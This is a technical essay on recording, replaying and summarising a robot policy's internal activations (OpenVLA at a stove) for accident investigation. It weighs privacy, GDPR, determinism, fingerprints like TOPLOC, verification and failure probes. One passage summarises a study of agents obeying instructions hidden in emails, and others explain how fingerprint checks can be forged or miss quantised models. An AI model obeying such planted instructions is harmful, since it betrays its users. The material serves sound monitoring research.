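OpenVLA uses the encoders SigLIP and DINOv2. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) shows images rebuilt from SigLIP's features, and *Readout Representation* (2025) shows images rebuilt from those of the largest version of DINOv2. The method in *Readout Representation* was unstable on CLIP, an older encoder, and often returned a single flat colour. A different method might succeed on CLIP, so these failures do not show that its features are safe to share.

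An attacker may not need to reconstruct an image to learn what it shows. *CapRecover* (2025) describes an attack that turns intermediate image features directly into a written description. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) reports recovering captions, objects and the relations between them from compressed image embeddings. A description such as "A woman is lying on the kitchen floor" is private information even if nobody can reconstruct her face.

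People can also be identified by how they move. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots, describes a surgical VLA model with a separate embedding for each surgeon, which captured enough of the surgeon's style and skill to identify them. A household robot that adapts to its owner's habits could store similar identifying information.

### Data minimisation and storage limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and the available technology. Better inversion attacks can therefore turn data that once seemed anonymous into personal data.

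A log of activations relates to an identifiable household if the manufacturer files it under a customer's account or a robot's serial number. In many cases, then, identifying the household will not depend on inversion, which means reconstructing the scene from the activations. Inversion matters more for guests, children and cleaners, who are harder to link to a log.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that systems storing hidden states should have the same obligations as systems storing the original text. They contrast this with the position of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data. That position concerns what a model retains from training and does not cover the activations it computes from a user's input. Nikolaou and colleagues' argument is strong for text, but their theorem doesn't extend to a robot's images.

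If the log is personal data, the GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits it to what is necessary for a stated purpose. It is fairly easy to justify saving 30 seconds of activations after a hard knock to the arm as accident investigation, but much harder to justify saving every layer all day in case a future researcher finds a use for it. However, a narrow log may leave out the layer needed to explain the accident.

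Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no number of days, so the manufacturer has to choose a period and justify it. It might delete routine buffers within minutes but keep the recording of the falling pan until the owner's claim is settled. Minimum retention periods in the EU's AI Act may also apply to some logs.

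The GDPR generally doesn't apply to an owner who uses the robot for purely personal purposes, but it does apply to a manufacturer that collects the logs. The manufacturer may have to respond if a guest asks for a copy of their data or asks to have it deleted. Searching activations for one person would be very difficult, so the log needs at least reliable timestamps and a record of which robot produced it.

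Keeping less data doesn't automatically protect people. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) simulated household robots that sent out only the information needed for a task. In their main test, the robot navigated equally well with three kinds of map, but an attacker could match a slightly altered map to the right scene 97% of the time for one kind and 53% for another. A map showing only which spaces connect revealed more than one with rescaled coordinates, although it contained less explicit detail. In a second set of simulated houses, the map with rescaled coordinates revealed more.

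Another change in the same study worked much better. When the robot sent a target region instead of the name of the object it was fetching, the attacker's score for guessing the object's type fell from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. A manufacturer would therefore have to test each reduced log against an attacker before calling it private.

### What each safeguard leaves exposed

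Encryption protects a log from someone who steals the robot or copies its drive, but not from someone who has the key. The robot could encrypt each recording with a public key while an independent body holds the private key, so that the manufacturer couldn't open the recording alone. The activations would still be readable in the robot's memory while the model ran.

Computing on encrypted data would close that gap, but it is far too slow for a robot. Luo and colleagues cite a system that takes about 14 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter language model. A processor can compute at nearly normal speed inside a protected area that other software can't read, but this requires special hardware.

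Access control is difficult because an investigator needs much of what an attacker needs. To learn what caused the gripper to close, the investigator has to rerun the model with changed activations, which requires both the weights and the states. SIPIT and Dong and colleagues' strongest attack require the same two things. Withholding the weights doesn't help if the policy is public, as OpenVLA is. A manufacturer can instead let investigators work on its own computers, record what they open and prevent them from taking copies. This limits theft but also gives the manufacturer control over the investigation.

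Deleting recordings soon after they are made limits how much anyone can steal at once about a household's life. It doesn't protect the recording kept after an accident, which may show the owner injured. It also fails if an old backup or a developer's test copy survives the deletion.

With on-device analysis, the robot computes a few scores and discards the activations. For the stove, it might save only the probability that the handle was between the gripper's jaws and the probability that a person was within reach. Those scores reveal far less than an image, though a long record of the second score would show when someone was at home. An investigator who doubted the scores would have nothing to check them against.

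Engineers can also change the activations before saving them. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Gemma4 with an attacker who retrained on the altered data. The attacker still read 18 of 24 codes after they added noise, and 19 after they reduced each number to 3 bits. The attacker read none when they averaged neighbouring image tokens, which cut the grid from 12 by 22 to 6 by 11. In the stove example, the same averaging could destroy the evidence, because the handle may fill only one or two patches.

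Shuffling or dropping tokens may not stop someone from rebuilding the image. *Position Matters* (2026) describes an attack that predicts where each token belongs, fills in the missing ones and then reconstructs the image. *TrustCLIP* (2026) proposes a more targeted defence, a small network trained against an attacker to make images harder to rebuild while preserving their meaning. An investigator might still be able to use such features, but someone else might also be able to use them to get a description of the scene.

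These protections do little if the robot saves its camera video in the same file, because anyone who opens the file can watch the video. The danger of mistaking activations for anonymous data is greatest when a company deletes or blurs the video but keeps the activations.

### Activations as trade secrets

Activations also contain information about a manufacturer's model, which gives the manufacturer its own reason to keep them private. Dong and colleagues showed that activations can reveal which public model a company started from. They trained small networks to recognise activations from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and the networks identified the origin of modified versions almost perfectly.

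The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3 to reproduce the states of a medical model derived from it. Using this copy raised the F1 score of their inversion attack on mental health messages from 32 to 43, so the copy was useful but far from exact. They had started with a public model that was already very similar to the medical one.

Activations could still be more useful to a competitor than a robot's movements. In one step, OpenVLA outputs seven action tokens, while its residual stream contains more than 33 million numbers that a copy could learn to match. A competitor would need such records from many different scenes, so 30 seconds from one accident would reveal much less than a fleet's continuous logs. Trade secrecy is therefore a better reason to restrict bulk collection than to refuse an investigator the recording of a single accident.

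## Recording inputs and recomputing the states later

A network's activations depend on its weights, its input, whatever it carried over from earlier steps and any random numbers it drew. In symbols,

activations = F(θ, x, c, z)

where θ stands for the weights, x for the input, c for the carried-over state, z for the random numbers and F for the program that runs the model. A robot that saves everything in the brackets doesn't have to save the activations, because an investigator can run the same model on the same data and compute them again. Engineers call this replay. The robot at the stove would save 2.7 GB of images an hour instead of 1.3 TB of residual stream.

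With replay, engineers also don't have to guess in advance which layer will matter. The investigator can hook every layer, save the attention weights, and run the model again if the first choice was wrong. The investigator can also use slow tools. The 30 seconds before the pan fell contain 150 control steps, which an RTX 4090 can rerun in 25 seconds, so even a tool that made the model ten times slower would finish in about four minutes.

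A replay may not reproduce the original states if the log doesn't contain the exact input, or if F gives slightly different results on another chip or with other software.

### What the robot has to save

| What to save | For OpenVLA at the stove | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image, exactly as the model received it | One image of 224 by 224 pixels | 151 KB per step |
| Full prompt, including wording the software adds | 18 tokens | Under 100 bytes per step |
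| Joint readings | None | 0 |
| State carried over from earlier steps | None | 0 |
| Random numbers | None, if the model always picks the top-scoring token | 0 |
| Action tokens | Seven tokens | 14 bytes per step |
| Weights | A code in the log that identifies the version, and one copy at the manufacturer | About 15 GB per version |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the inference engine and driver, number format, type of chip | Under 1 KB |

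Recomputing the states of other policies requires more recorded data. π0 also reads the robot's joint positions, and it starts each chunk of actions from random noise, which would take a few kilobytes to store. Saving only the random number generator's seed is riskier if the policy runs on a shared server, because other requests may change the order in which the server hands out the numbers. *CoRun* avoids this by giving each request its own generator state. For a navigation model that carries a KV cache from step to step, the record must include either the cache or every input since the cache was last empty.

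Researchers have made mistakes even with the prompt, which looks like the easiest item to save. The standard template for the language model Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran tests that continued past midnight, and the new date alone made as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to give different results on different GPUs.

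*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studies software agents that read untrusted material, such as emails with an attacker's instructions hidden in them. Sinha used probes on the agent's activations to predict whether it would obey those instructions. Each activation is labeled by the kind of prompt it came from. An "exact prefix" is the text the model received when it made the decision, while a "normalized replay" is a prompt rebuilt from fields in the exported record. If the rebuilt prompt differs from the original, the probe may detect differences introduced by the rebuilding.

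Something similar happened in Sinha's early runs. The prompts contained the agent's proposed action and information about the attack, which inflated the results. Sinha found the leak because every run saved its settings and a hash of each prompt, a short code that changes if the text does. An investigator could make the same mistake with the pan by feeding the model all seven action tokens and then claiming that a probe had "predicted" the gripper's closure. If the robot logged a hash of the input with each command, the investigator could at least confirm that the saved image was the one the model used.

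### Why the same input can give different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

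The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how it divides the work to keep its processing units busy. *CoRun* gives the example of adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the GPU has only that one sum to compute, it gives half to each of two units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four such sums, it gives each unit whole sums, and the unit adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

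Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences to the number of requests a server processes in one batch, which depends on who else is using it. Many engineers had blamed parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical bits every time. The company also asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

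The company's solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the inference engine SGLang adopted the approach.

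Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. In *CoRun*, batch-invariant kernels raised the time for one decode step of a large model from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut throughput by up to 74%. They can also slow requests that don't need repeatable results. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the 11 requests on a server needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%.

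*CoRun* proposes keeping the fast kernels and holding batch sizes constant instead. It runs each prefill alone and fills every decode batch up to the same size with dummy tokens, which reduced the decode step to 32.6 milliseconds. The method suits a busy server, because with a single request nearly all the work goes into dummy tokens. With more than 64 slots, it became slower than batch-invariant kernels.

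Repeatable kernels are not enough to reproduce the states on a server. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache determine which tokens and stored keys the kernels receive, so the recomputed states can still differ if the engine supplies a different input.

### The robot's advantage

A robot that runs its own policy always uses a batch size of one, which removes the main cause of these differences. If the investigator uses the same type of computer and the same software, the replay could match the original bit for bit without special kernels or any loss of speed. If the robot instead sends its images to a shared server, the batch size can vary, and its operator would have to use slower deterministic kernels or accept an approximate replay.

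The investigator still has to repeat the passes as they originally happened. An exact replay of OpenVLA through its first six action tokens needs the original prefill followed by six decode passes. A GPU processes tokens several times faster in a prefill than in a decode, but feeding in the image, the instruction and the six action tokens all at once changes the sizes of the matrices being multiplied, and therefore the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

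The manufacturer also has to keep the compiled program, because rebuilding it from source code may produce different kernels. Some compilers time several versions of a kernel on the machine and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on three types of GPU, it chose the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine shapes, because the versions were nearly equal in speed and the fastest one varied between timings.

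Recomputing the same states on a different chip is harder. Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in units called tensor cores, whose internal rounding is undocumented and differs between generations. The methods in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and *CoRun* don't guarantee bitwise identical results across hardware.

Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, a system designed to produce identical results on different GPU models. It avoids tensor cores, uses arithmetic whose rounding follows a public standard, and derives the order of addition from the matrix shape alone. In seven test cases, its results were identical on the A100, L40S and H100. An earlier method, LayerCast, uses 4-byte arithmetic to reduce the differences but doesn't fix the order of addition, and its results didn't match across all three chips in any of the seven cases. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

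However, that comparison is with a slow method, and ReproFuse would help an investigator only if the robot had been using it while it worked. ReproFuse also covers only the multiplications by weight matrices, leaving attention and normalisation to the engine, and all three chips are server hardware. Cooper and colleagues describe another approach that adds no computation on the robot. Their program, Hawkeye, imitates the tensor cores of particular Nvidia chips on an ordinary CPU. It is about ten times slower, which would be too slow to control an arm but hardly matters in an investigation.

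### Telling rounding from a real discrepancy

If an exact match isn't possible, the investigator needs to know how much disagreement to tolerate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test customers can use to check that a company is running the model it advertises. The customer reruns the model on a trusted system with the same random seed, supplies the company's tokens one after another, and checks which token the trusted system would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Where they didn't, usually only two or three candidates were possible.

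For each mismatch, the test measures how far the recorded token was from winning:

margin = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[r] + T·g[r])

Here r is the recorded token, v is the token the verifier would have chosen, ℓ is the model's score for a token, T is the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice is) and g is random noise generated from the shared seed. If OpenVLA always takes the top-scoring token, it doesn't need the noise, and the margin is the difference between the two scores. If the replay scores "stay open" slightly above the recorded "close", rounding explains it, but if the gap is wide, the robot was probably running something else.

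This check needs no extra logging, because the robot already logs its commands. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model that was secretly running with 4-bit weights almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.999) from 300 tokens. OpenVLA produces that many in 43 control steps, or about nine seconds. The test used language models, though, and nobody knows whether action tokens would reveal the change as quickly. One advantage for robots is that each of OpenVLA's control steps starts from a new recorded image, so a mismatch in one step doesn't spread to the next the way it would in a long chatbot answer.

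A replay needs to be compared with the original run even if the manufacturer is honest. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug in its service had kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and had gone unnoticed for weeks. If the robot at the stove had such a bug, a replay on software without the bug would produce sensible activations and a sensible command, but the robot would not have computed either of them.

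### TOPLOC, a fingerprint of the original run

An investigator can learn little about what happened inside the network from seven action tokens. The robot could also save a fingerprint of its activations, which the investigator would compare with the replay. A single rounding difference completely changes an ordinary cryptographic hash, so the fingerprint has to tolerate rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does.

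The method picks out the 128 activations with the largest magnitude after the last layer, along with their positions. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, which often result from subtracting two nearly equal values. In a test with 2,000 prompts, Ong and colleagues compared exponents, the parts of stored numbers that give their rough size. The exponents agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

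Storing 128 positions and their values directly would take 768 bytes, 4 for each position and 2 for each value. TOPLOC instead stores the polynomial of degree 127 or less that passes through all 128 points, so evaluating it at a position returns the value there. Its 128 coefficients take 2 bytes each, or 256 bytes in total.

The calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, to avoid more rounding. Positions can be too large for this, so TOPLOC divides each one by a number m and keeps the remainder. It must choose m so that no two positions share a remainder. For example, with positions 5, 9 and 12, m = 4 fails because 5 and 9 both leave 1, but m = 5 works because the remainders are 0, 4 and 2. The coefficients take up 256 bytes and m takes up 2, for a total of 258.

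To check a run, the verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded output through the model, finds the 128 largest values in the result, and evaluates P at their positions. It then compares each value with the one P returns. If their exponents differ, the verifier counts a mismatch; otherwise it compares their mantissas, which hold the numbers' digits. For models that use 2-byte numbers, the run fails if more than 38 exponents differ, the average difference between mantissas exceeds 10, or the median exceeds 8.

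| What the verifier compared | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, on an A100 or on one or two RTX 4090s | At most 20 |
| Same model, with three attention kernels | At most 28 |
| Limit for passing | 38 |
| Same model, with an instruction secretly added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues set the limits after looking at the error statistics, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about hardware they hadn't tried. The fingerprint needs very little storage or computation. Each one covers 32 new tokens and takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the last layer's full activations. On a model with 13 billion parameters, producing it added 0.26 milliseconds per token.

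TOPLOC is worse at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight retraining or minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to catch reduced precision. This could matter for robots, which often run with 4-bit weights to save time. An investigator who replayed the accident with the full 16-bit weights might get a passing result even though the robot had run a slightly different model.

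Karvonen and colleagues also point out that such a fingerprint proves only that the model could have produced these activations from this text. A dishonest company could write the text itself, run it through the model and fingerprint the result. After an accident, a robot's manufacturer could do the same with a more favorable camera image. The fingerprint is therefore good evidence only if the robot stored it in tamper-evident storage at the time.

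### TOPLOC at the stove

Nobody appears to have tried TOPLOC on a robot policy, but the storage and computing time it would need are easy to estimate because OpenVLA's language model has the same width as one that Ong and colleagues tested. The robot could save one fingerprint for the image and instruction and another for the action. These would take up 516 bytes per step, or 9.3 MB an hour, which is a third of a percent of the space the images need. At 0.26 milliseconds for each of seven tokens, computing the fingerprints would take about 2 milliseconds of a 200-millisecond step, or somewhat longer on a robot's slower computer.

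It is much less certain that the fingerprint would catch the errors that matter. The image and instruction occupy 274 positions, each with 4,096 numbers, and the fingerprint would keep 128 of these 1.1 million numbers. A changed patch at the edge of the pan's handle might leave most of the 128 unchanged and pass the test. A manufacturer would have to alter single patches to measure how often the fingerprint misses such changes, and would also need new limits for its own chips. π0 would require a different design because it doesn't produce its actions token by token.

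### Proofs that need no trust

A stricter cryptographic alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output without revealing the model or the input. This would let a manufacturer protect its trade secrets and an owner keep the inside of their kitchen private.

These proofs take a long time to produce. Ong and colleagues quote 986 seconds to generate a proof for one forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a system called zkLLM, and 803 seconds to check it. Karvonen and colleagues cite the same two figures but describe both as work for the company running the model. They also cite a newer system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA. At that rate, the seven tokens of one OpenVLA action would take more than five hours, not counting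 the vision encoders.

No robot could produce such a proof while cooking, but a manufacturer could use the saved input to prove one disputed step afterwards. The proof would show whether the approved model outputs "close" for that image. It would keep the activations hidden, so it couldn't help anyone find out why the model produced that output.

### Robot policies rerun on recordings

Two studies from 2026 show what researchers can learn by rerunning robot policies on recorded data. Both recordings came from simulation, and neither study was designed to test how closely a rerun reproduces the original activations.

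*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) examines what happens inside three policies that make a robot follow a walking person when a bump turns the robot in a way it didn't command. All three policies processed the same recorded trajectories, saved without lossy compression, so each received identical images. A probe of the activations could often identify which way the bump had turned the robot.

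The researchers then rendered each rotation again in the opposite direction, keeping every earlier frame pixel-identical, and copied activations from this mirrored run into the original. Copying the whole state at the decision point reproduced 73–100% of the mirrored rotation's effect on the robot's next turn. Copying only the direction the probe had found reproduced less than 3%. The policies had encoded the rotation along that direction but made almost no use of that encoding.

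*Encoded but Not in Control*, the study of robots that went for the wrong object, also reran policies on recorded inputs. Jiang, Cao and colleagues took one successful simulated episode for each of four policies and recorded the policy's inputs every time it planned a new chunk of actions. They then repeated each calculation with a different instruction. They kept the images, robot state, history or cache, refinement schedule and starting noise the same, so any change in the output came from the instruction. After each layer of each refinement step, they converted the intermediate activations into a predicted action, which gives 180 predictions per plan for π0.5.

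A random sentence changed the predicted actions most, naming another object in the scene changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them least. So the instruction affected the calculation. But Jiang, Cao and colleagues didn't execute these alternative actions, and the size of a change doesn't show whether the arm would have moved toward the new object. When the policies controlled the simulated robot with the changed instruction, it went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials.

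### What would have happened otherwise

Replay can regenerate the state that led the gripper to close. The investigator can also use it to test whether the model still chooses "close" at that step when the feature for "gripper near handle" is switched on. If it doesn't, replay can't show what would have happened next, because the next image in the log was recorded after the gripper closed. To find out whether the pan would have fallen, the investigator needs a simulator or a physical reconstruction.

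Zlotnikov and colleagues used a simulator to study this kind of question. In their hardest test, a sudden rotation took the person out of view, and the policies lost 81–95% of their usual success. A simple controller then turned the robot back, using only moves the policy could make. For every policy in every set of scenes, the controller found the person again more often with the true direction than with a guessed one. The robots could therefore have recovered, but no one could have learned this from recordings of their failures.

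The same study tested retrained versions of one policy by replaying the original policy's actions up to the moment the person disappeared, then letting the new version take over. Every version therefore started from the same situation. Success rose by 5–8 percentage points after a sudden loss and by 12–22 points after a gradual one. An accident investigator could use the same method, replaying the approach to the pan and then handing control to a policy with a repaired grasp.

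The pan is harder to simulate than a walking person, because whether it falls depends on its weight, the friction of the handle and a few millimetres of contact. A small error in any of these could reverse the simulator's result. Repeating the grasp with the real pan and the same model of robot might be more convincing, though the investigator would have to do it many times.

### Private images, old weights and old chips

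Replay doesn't solve the privacy problem. Saving an instruction's text reveals little more than saving its hidden states, but the saved images show the kitchen directly, and more sharply than the published reconstructions from activations do.

Some common privacy protections also make the replay inaccurate. For example, blurring a guest's face in the recorded images changes the input, so the recomputed activations differ from the original ones. The robot would have to encrypt the unaltered images and give a blurred copy to anyone without the key.

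The inputs are small, so it is practical to keep them all on the robot and delete them on a schedule. The last 30 seconds of OpenVLA's images fit into 23 MB, compared with 11 GB for the residual stream. The last 20 minutes fit into less than 1 GB. If the robot laid a tea towel beside a burner during that time, an investigator could rerun the model on the saved images and examine any layer. Images from a four-hour working day take up 11 GB, about as much as 30 seconds of the residual stream.

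Keeping old weights takes little storage if all robots share them. A manufacturer that released a new version every week for ten years would accumulate 520 versions of 15 GB each, or 7.8 TB. A robot that learns from its owner is harder to handle, because its own weights must be saved after every change. If a robot relies on another company's model, as some household robots already do, the manufacturer has no weights to keep. Its contract would have to require the other company to preserve the model and rerun it on request.

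Old chips are a bigger problem because they break and manufacturers stop selling them. A company could store a few computers of each type and test them occasionally. It could also prepare for their loss by running the same recordings on the old chip and its replacement while both are available. Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerances similarly, by collecting the differences between several systems known to be honest. If the old and new chips disagree about one gripper command in a thousand, and only when two scores are nearly tied, an investigator can use the new chip for most accidents and the old one for near ties.

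## Storing compact measurements of the activations

Replay depends on someone keeping the right weights, software and chip, and it requires the robot to save pictures of its owner's kitchen. Engineers can avoid both requirements by having the robot measure the activations as the model produces them, save the measurements and discard the activations. A single score, such as the probability that the handle is between the gripper's jaws, takes 2 bytes. At five steps a second, that comes to 36 KB an hour, compared with 1.3 TB for OpenVLA's residual stream. An investigator could read the score ten years later without running the model.

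In exchange, the engineers have to decide before the accident what to measure. They also have to assume that the score means the same thing in the owner's kitchen as it did in their lab, and several robot studies from 2026 show how often that assumption fails.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

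p = σ(w · (h − m)/s + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, and m and s are the average and spread of each of its numbers across the training data. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b, which total 4,097 numbers for one vector from OpenVLA's residual stream.

To build a probe for the pan, engineers would have the robot attempt many grasps and save an activation from each step. They would set the label y to 1 if the handle was between the jaws at that step and to 0 if it wasn't. A training program then adjusts w and b to make the average of

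−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible. This penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The policy itself doesn't change.

Labeling the data is usually the most laborious part of training a probe. A simulator can supply the position of a pan's handle, but in a real kitchen someone has to measure it. For probes that predict failure, researchers often know only that an attempt failed, not when it went wrong. If they label every step of a failed attempt as a failure, the probe learns to classify even a good approach to the pan as a failure.

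Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this problem by training a detector on comparisons. It learns to score the worst moment of a failed attempt higher than the worst moment of a successful one. Within a failed attempt, it treats the sharpest rise in its score as the start of the failure and learns to score later steps higher than earlier ones. Its alarms came close to the annotated failure times, which were not used in training.

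Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, don't need failed attempts at all. They train a linear probe on successful ones to estimate how much of the task remains. At step t of an attempt that lasts T steps, the label is 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 to 0. While the robot works, the monitor computes

lag = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful attempt)

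and raises an alarm when the lag grows too large. At the stove, the lag would probably grow after the pan fell, because the robot would get no closer to putting it in the sink. That record would help an investigator date the failure but not explain it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe answers one question. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many features at once, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature means. It converts an activation x into feature strengths and then tries to rebuild x from them:

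f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σ αᵢuᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are off. Each feature i has a fixed direction uᵢ, and its strength αᵢ is the corresponding entry of f times a fixed scale. The training program adjusts all of these, along with the constants b and c, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

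Ahmed and colleagues trained such a network on layer 20 of OpenVLA. It has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at any one position. A robot could save only the active ones, using 2 bytes for each feature's number and 2 for its strength. That is about 200 bytes per position instead of 8 KB. For all 280 positions at five steps a second, the log would shrink from 41 GB an hour to 1 GB, a little over a third of the space the uncompressed images take up.

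On one group of tasks, the features left 19.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and 22.3% when the objects started in new positions. If the network stored the handle's position in the unexplained part, the log wouldn't contain it.

The features also start without names. In earlier work, a person looked at the inputs that activated a feature most strongly and wrote down what they had in common. Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed rule. They list possible concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next", and have the simulator mark the frames where each one is true. A feature qualifies for a concept's name if it fires at least 50 times, the concept is true at least 90% of those times, and the feature fires on at least 5% of the frames where the concept is true. The name counts only if the feature passes again on new attempts, with firings from at least five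 attempts and no more than half from any one attempt.

The 5% condition matters to an auditor because a feature can be named "gripper near bowl" even if it is inactive in 95% of the frames where the gripper is near the bowl. When the feature is active, the gripper is probably near the bowl, but an inactive feature is much weaker evidence that the gripper is elsewhere, unless several features share the name and all of them are inactive.

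### Attention summaries

Attention can also be recorded compactly. Glassbox, a Red Hat AI plugin described in a post on vLLM's blog, computes a few numbers for each attention head while the inference engine runs.

A head's scores form a matrix S = QKᵀ, where the rows of Q are the head's queries and the rows of K are its keys. The matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens. To measure how concentrated these scores are, glassbox estimates the largest singular values of S, which are the strengths of the separate patterns that add up to the matrix. If the largest value is many times the second, a single pattern dominates the head's scores.

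The method for estimating singular values only needs to multiply S by a series of vectors, so glassbox never has to form the matrix. For a vector v,

Sv = Q(Kᵀv)

The program multiplies Kᵀ by v, which gives a vector the length of one key, and then multiplies Q by the result. With L tokens and keys of d numbers, this takes 2Ld multiplications, while forming S takes L²d. One head of OpenVLA, with 280 tokens and keys of 128 numbers, needs about 72,000 multiplications for each vector, compared with about 10 million to form S. The saving grows quickly with longer inputs.

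The final attention weights, A = softmax(S/√d), are harder to measure because the softmax prevents this split. Glassbox therefore uses a kernel that works in blocks, like FlashAttention, but replaces the tokens' value vectors with its own test vectors.

In the blog's example, the language model OPT-125m continues a sentence about artificial intelligence. In layer 1, the ratio of the two largest singular values stays between 12.5 and 14.4. In layer 3, it falls from 12.2 to 5.3 as the text goes on. Red Hat interprets this to mean that layer 1 follows a fixed pattern based on position, while layer 3 spreads its attention as the text becomes more varied. The example covers one prompt on a tiny model, and the post leaves the plugin's overhead and its ability to predict failures to future work.

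Glassbox would also need changes before it could run on a robot. With the sample settings, it takes a measurement every 32 or 64 tokens, but OpenVLA generates only seven tokens per control step, so the plugin might never take one. The sample command for serving a model switches off CUDA graphs, which would slow decoding.

Even with those problems solved, the ratio wouldn't show which image patches the gripper command drew on. An investigator would learn more about this from the few largest weights, which FlashInspect saves.

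### A probe on OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren tested a linear probe as an early warning in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks and put a black rectangle over part of each camera image, which cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They saved one activation from each control step and trained the probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure.

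On failed attempts, the probe at layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.972, so it scored a random step from just before a failure higher than a random other step 97.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also measured how much OpenVLA's commands changed when they shifted the image slightly. That measure scored 0.496, so the activations contained information about upcoming failures that the commands did not.

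The same test gave a less impressive AUPRC of 0.352, which means, roughly, that an average of 35% of the flagged steps came just before a failure. Both figures can be true because such steps are rare. Suppose a failed attempt lasts 400 steps, of which 16 count as "just before the failure". A threshold that catches 14 of those and wrongly flags only 7% of the rest produces 27 false alarms, so about a third of the flags are correct. That is still far better than the 4% expected by chance. The probe may also have lost some precision because it had learned to flag the 20 steps before a failure, while the test counted only the last 15.

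On images without the rectangle, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, at a threshold that 5% of steps exceeded. Stopping for each warning would make a robot very annoying to use. An investigator who already knows that the pan fell can tolerate more false alarms, but most of the flagged steps would still be the wrong ones.

The 0.972 is also a best case. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed, so it could have learned to recognise particular scenes or the rectangle covering part of the camera image. When they shifted the image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689 and the AUPRC to 0.062, even though the tasks and starting positions were still the same.

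### MIND and the dropped pan

Ahmed and colleagues built their monitor, MIND, on named features instead of a single probe. At each step, it records whether each feature is on, what fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it has been on, and how often it has switched. The failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so its difference from the score of an average successful step splits exactly into a share for each feature. Every alarm therefore comes with a list of the features that contributed to it.

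In one failed attempt, OpenVLA was supposed to put a black bowl on a plate. The alarm came 32 steps after the failure began, at step 66. Features that are on in every ordinary frame had turned off, which accounted for 32% of the rise in the score. The feature for closing the gripper accounted for 30% and the one for moving forward for 13%. No feature for "bowl grasped" came on. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a decision to close the gripper before the bowl was within reach.

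A similar record could distinguish between the two explanations of the accident at the stove. If the feature for "gripper near handle" was on when the gripper closed, the network had probably misjudged where the handle was. If only "gripper closes next" was on, the robot had probably decided to close the gripper too early. But the second conclusion depends on "gripper near handle" being off, and a feature can meet the naming rule even if it is off most of the time. The engineers would first have to measure how often "gripper near handle" comes on during good grasps.

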